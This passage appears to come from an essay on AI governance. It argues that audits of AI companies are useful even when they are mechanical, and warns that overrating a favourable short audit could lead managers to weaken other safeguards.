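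Audits can also be useful without judging culture well. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have found problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Even a fairly mechanical audit could establish whether an alert reached the right person or a test ran for as long as planned. Such an audit becomes dangerous when readers think it shows more than that. Investors and the public often expect a financial audit to guarantee there is no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. If an AI company's managers make the same mistake about a favourable three-week audit, they may relax their other safeguards, which would make the audit itself a latent condition.
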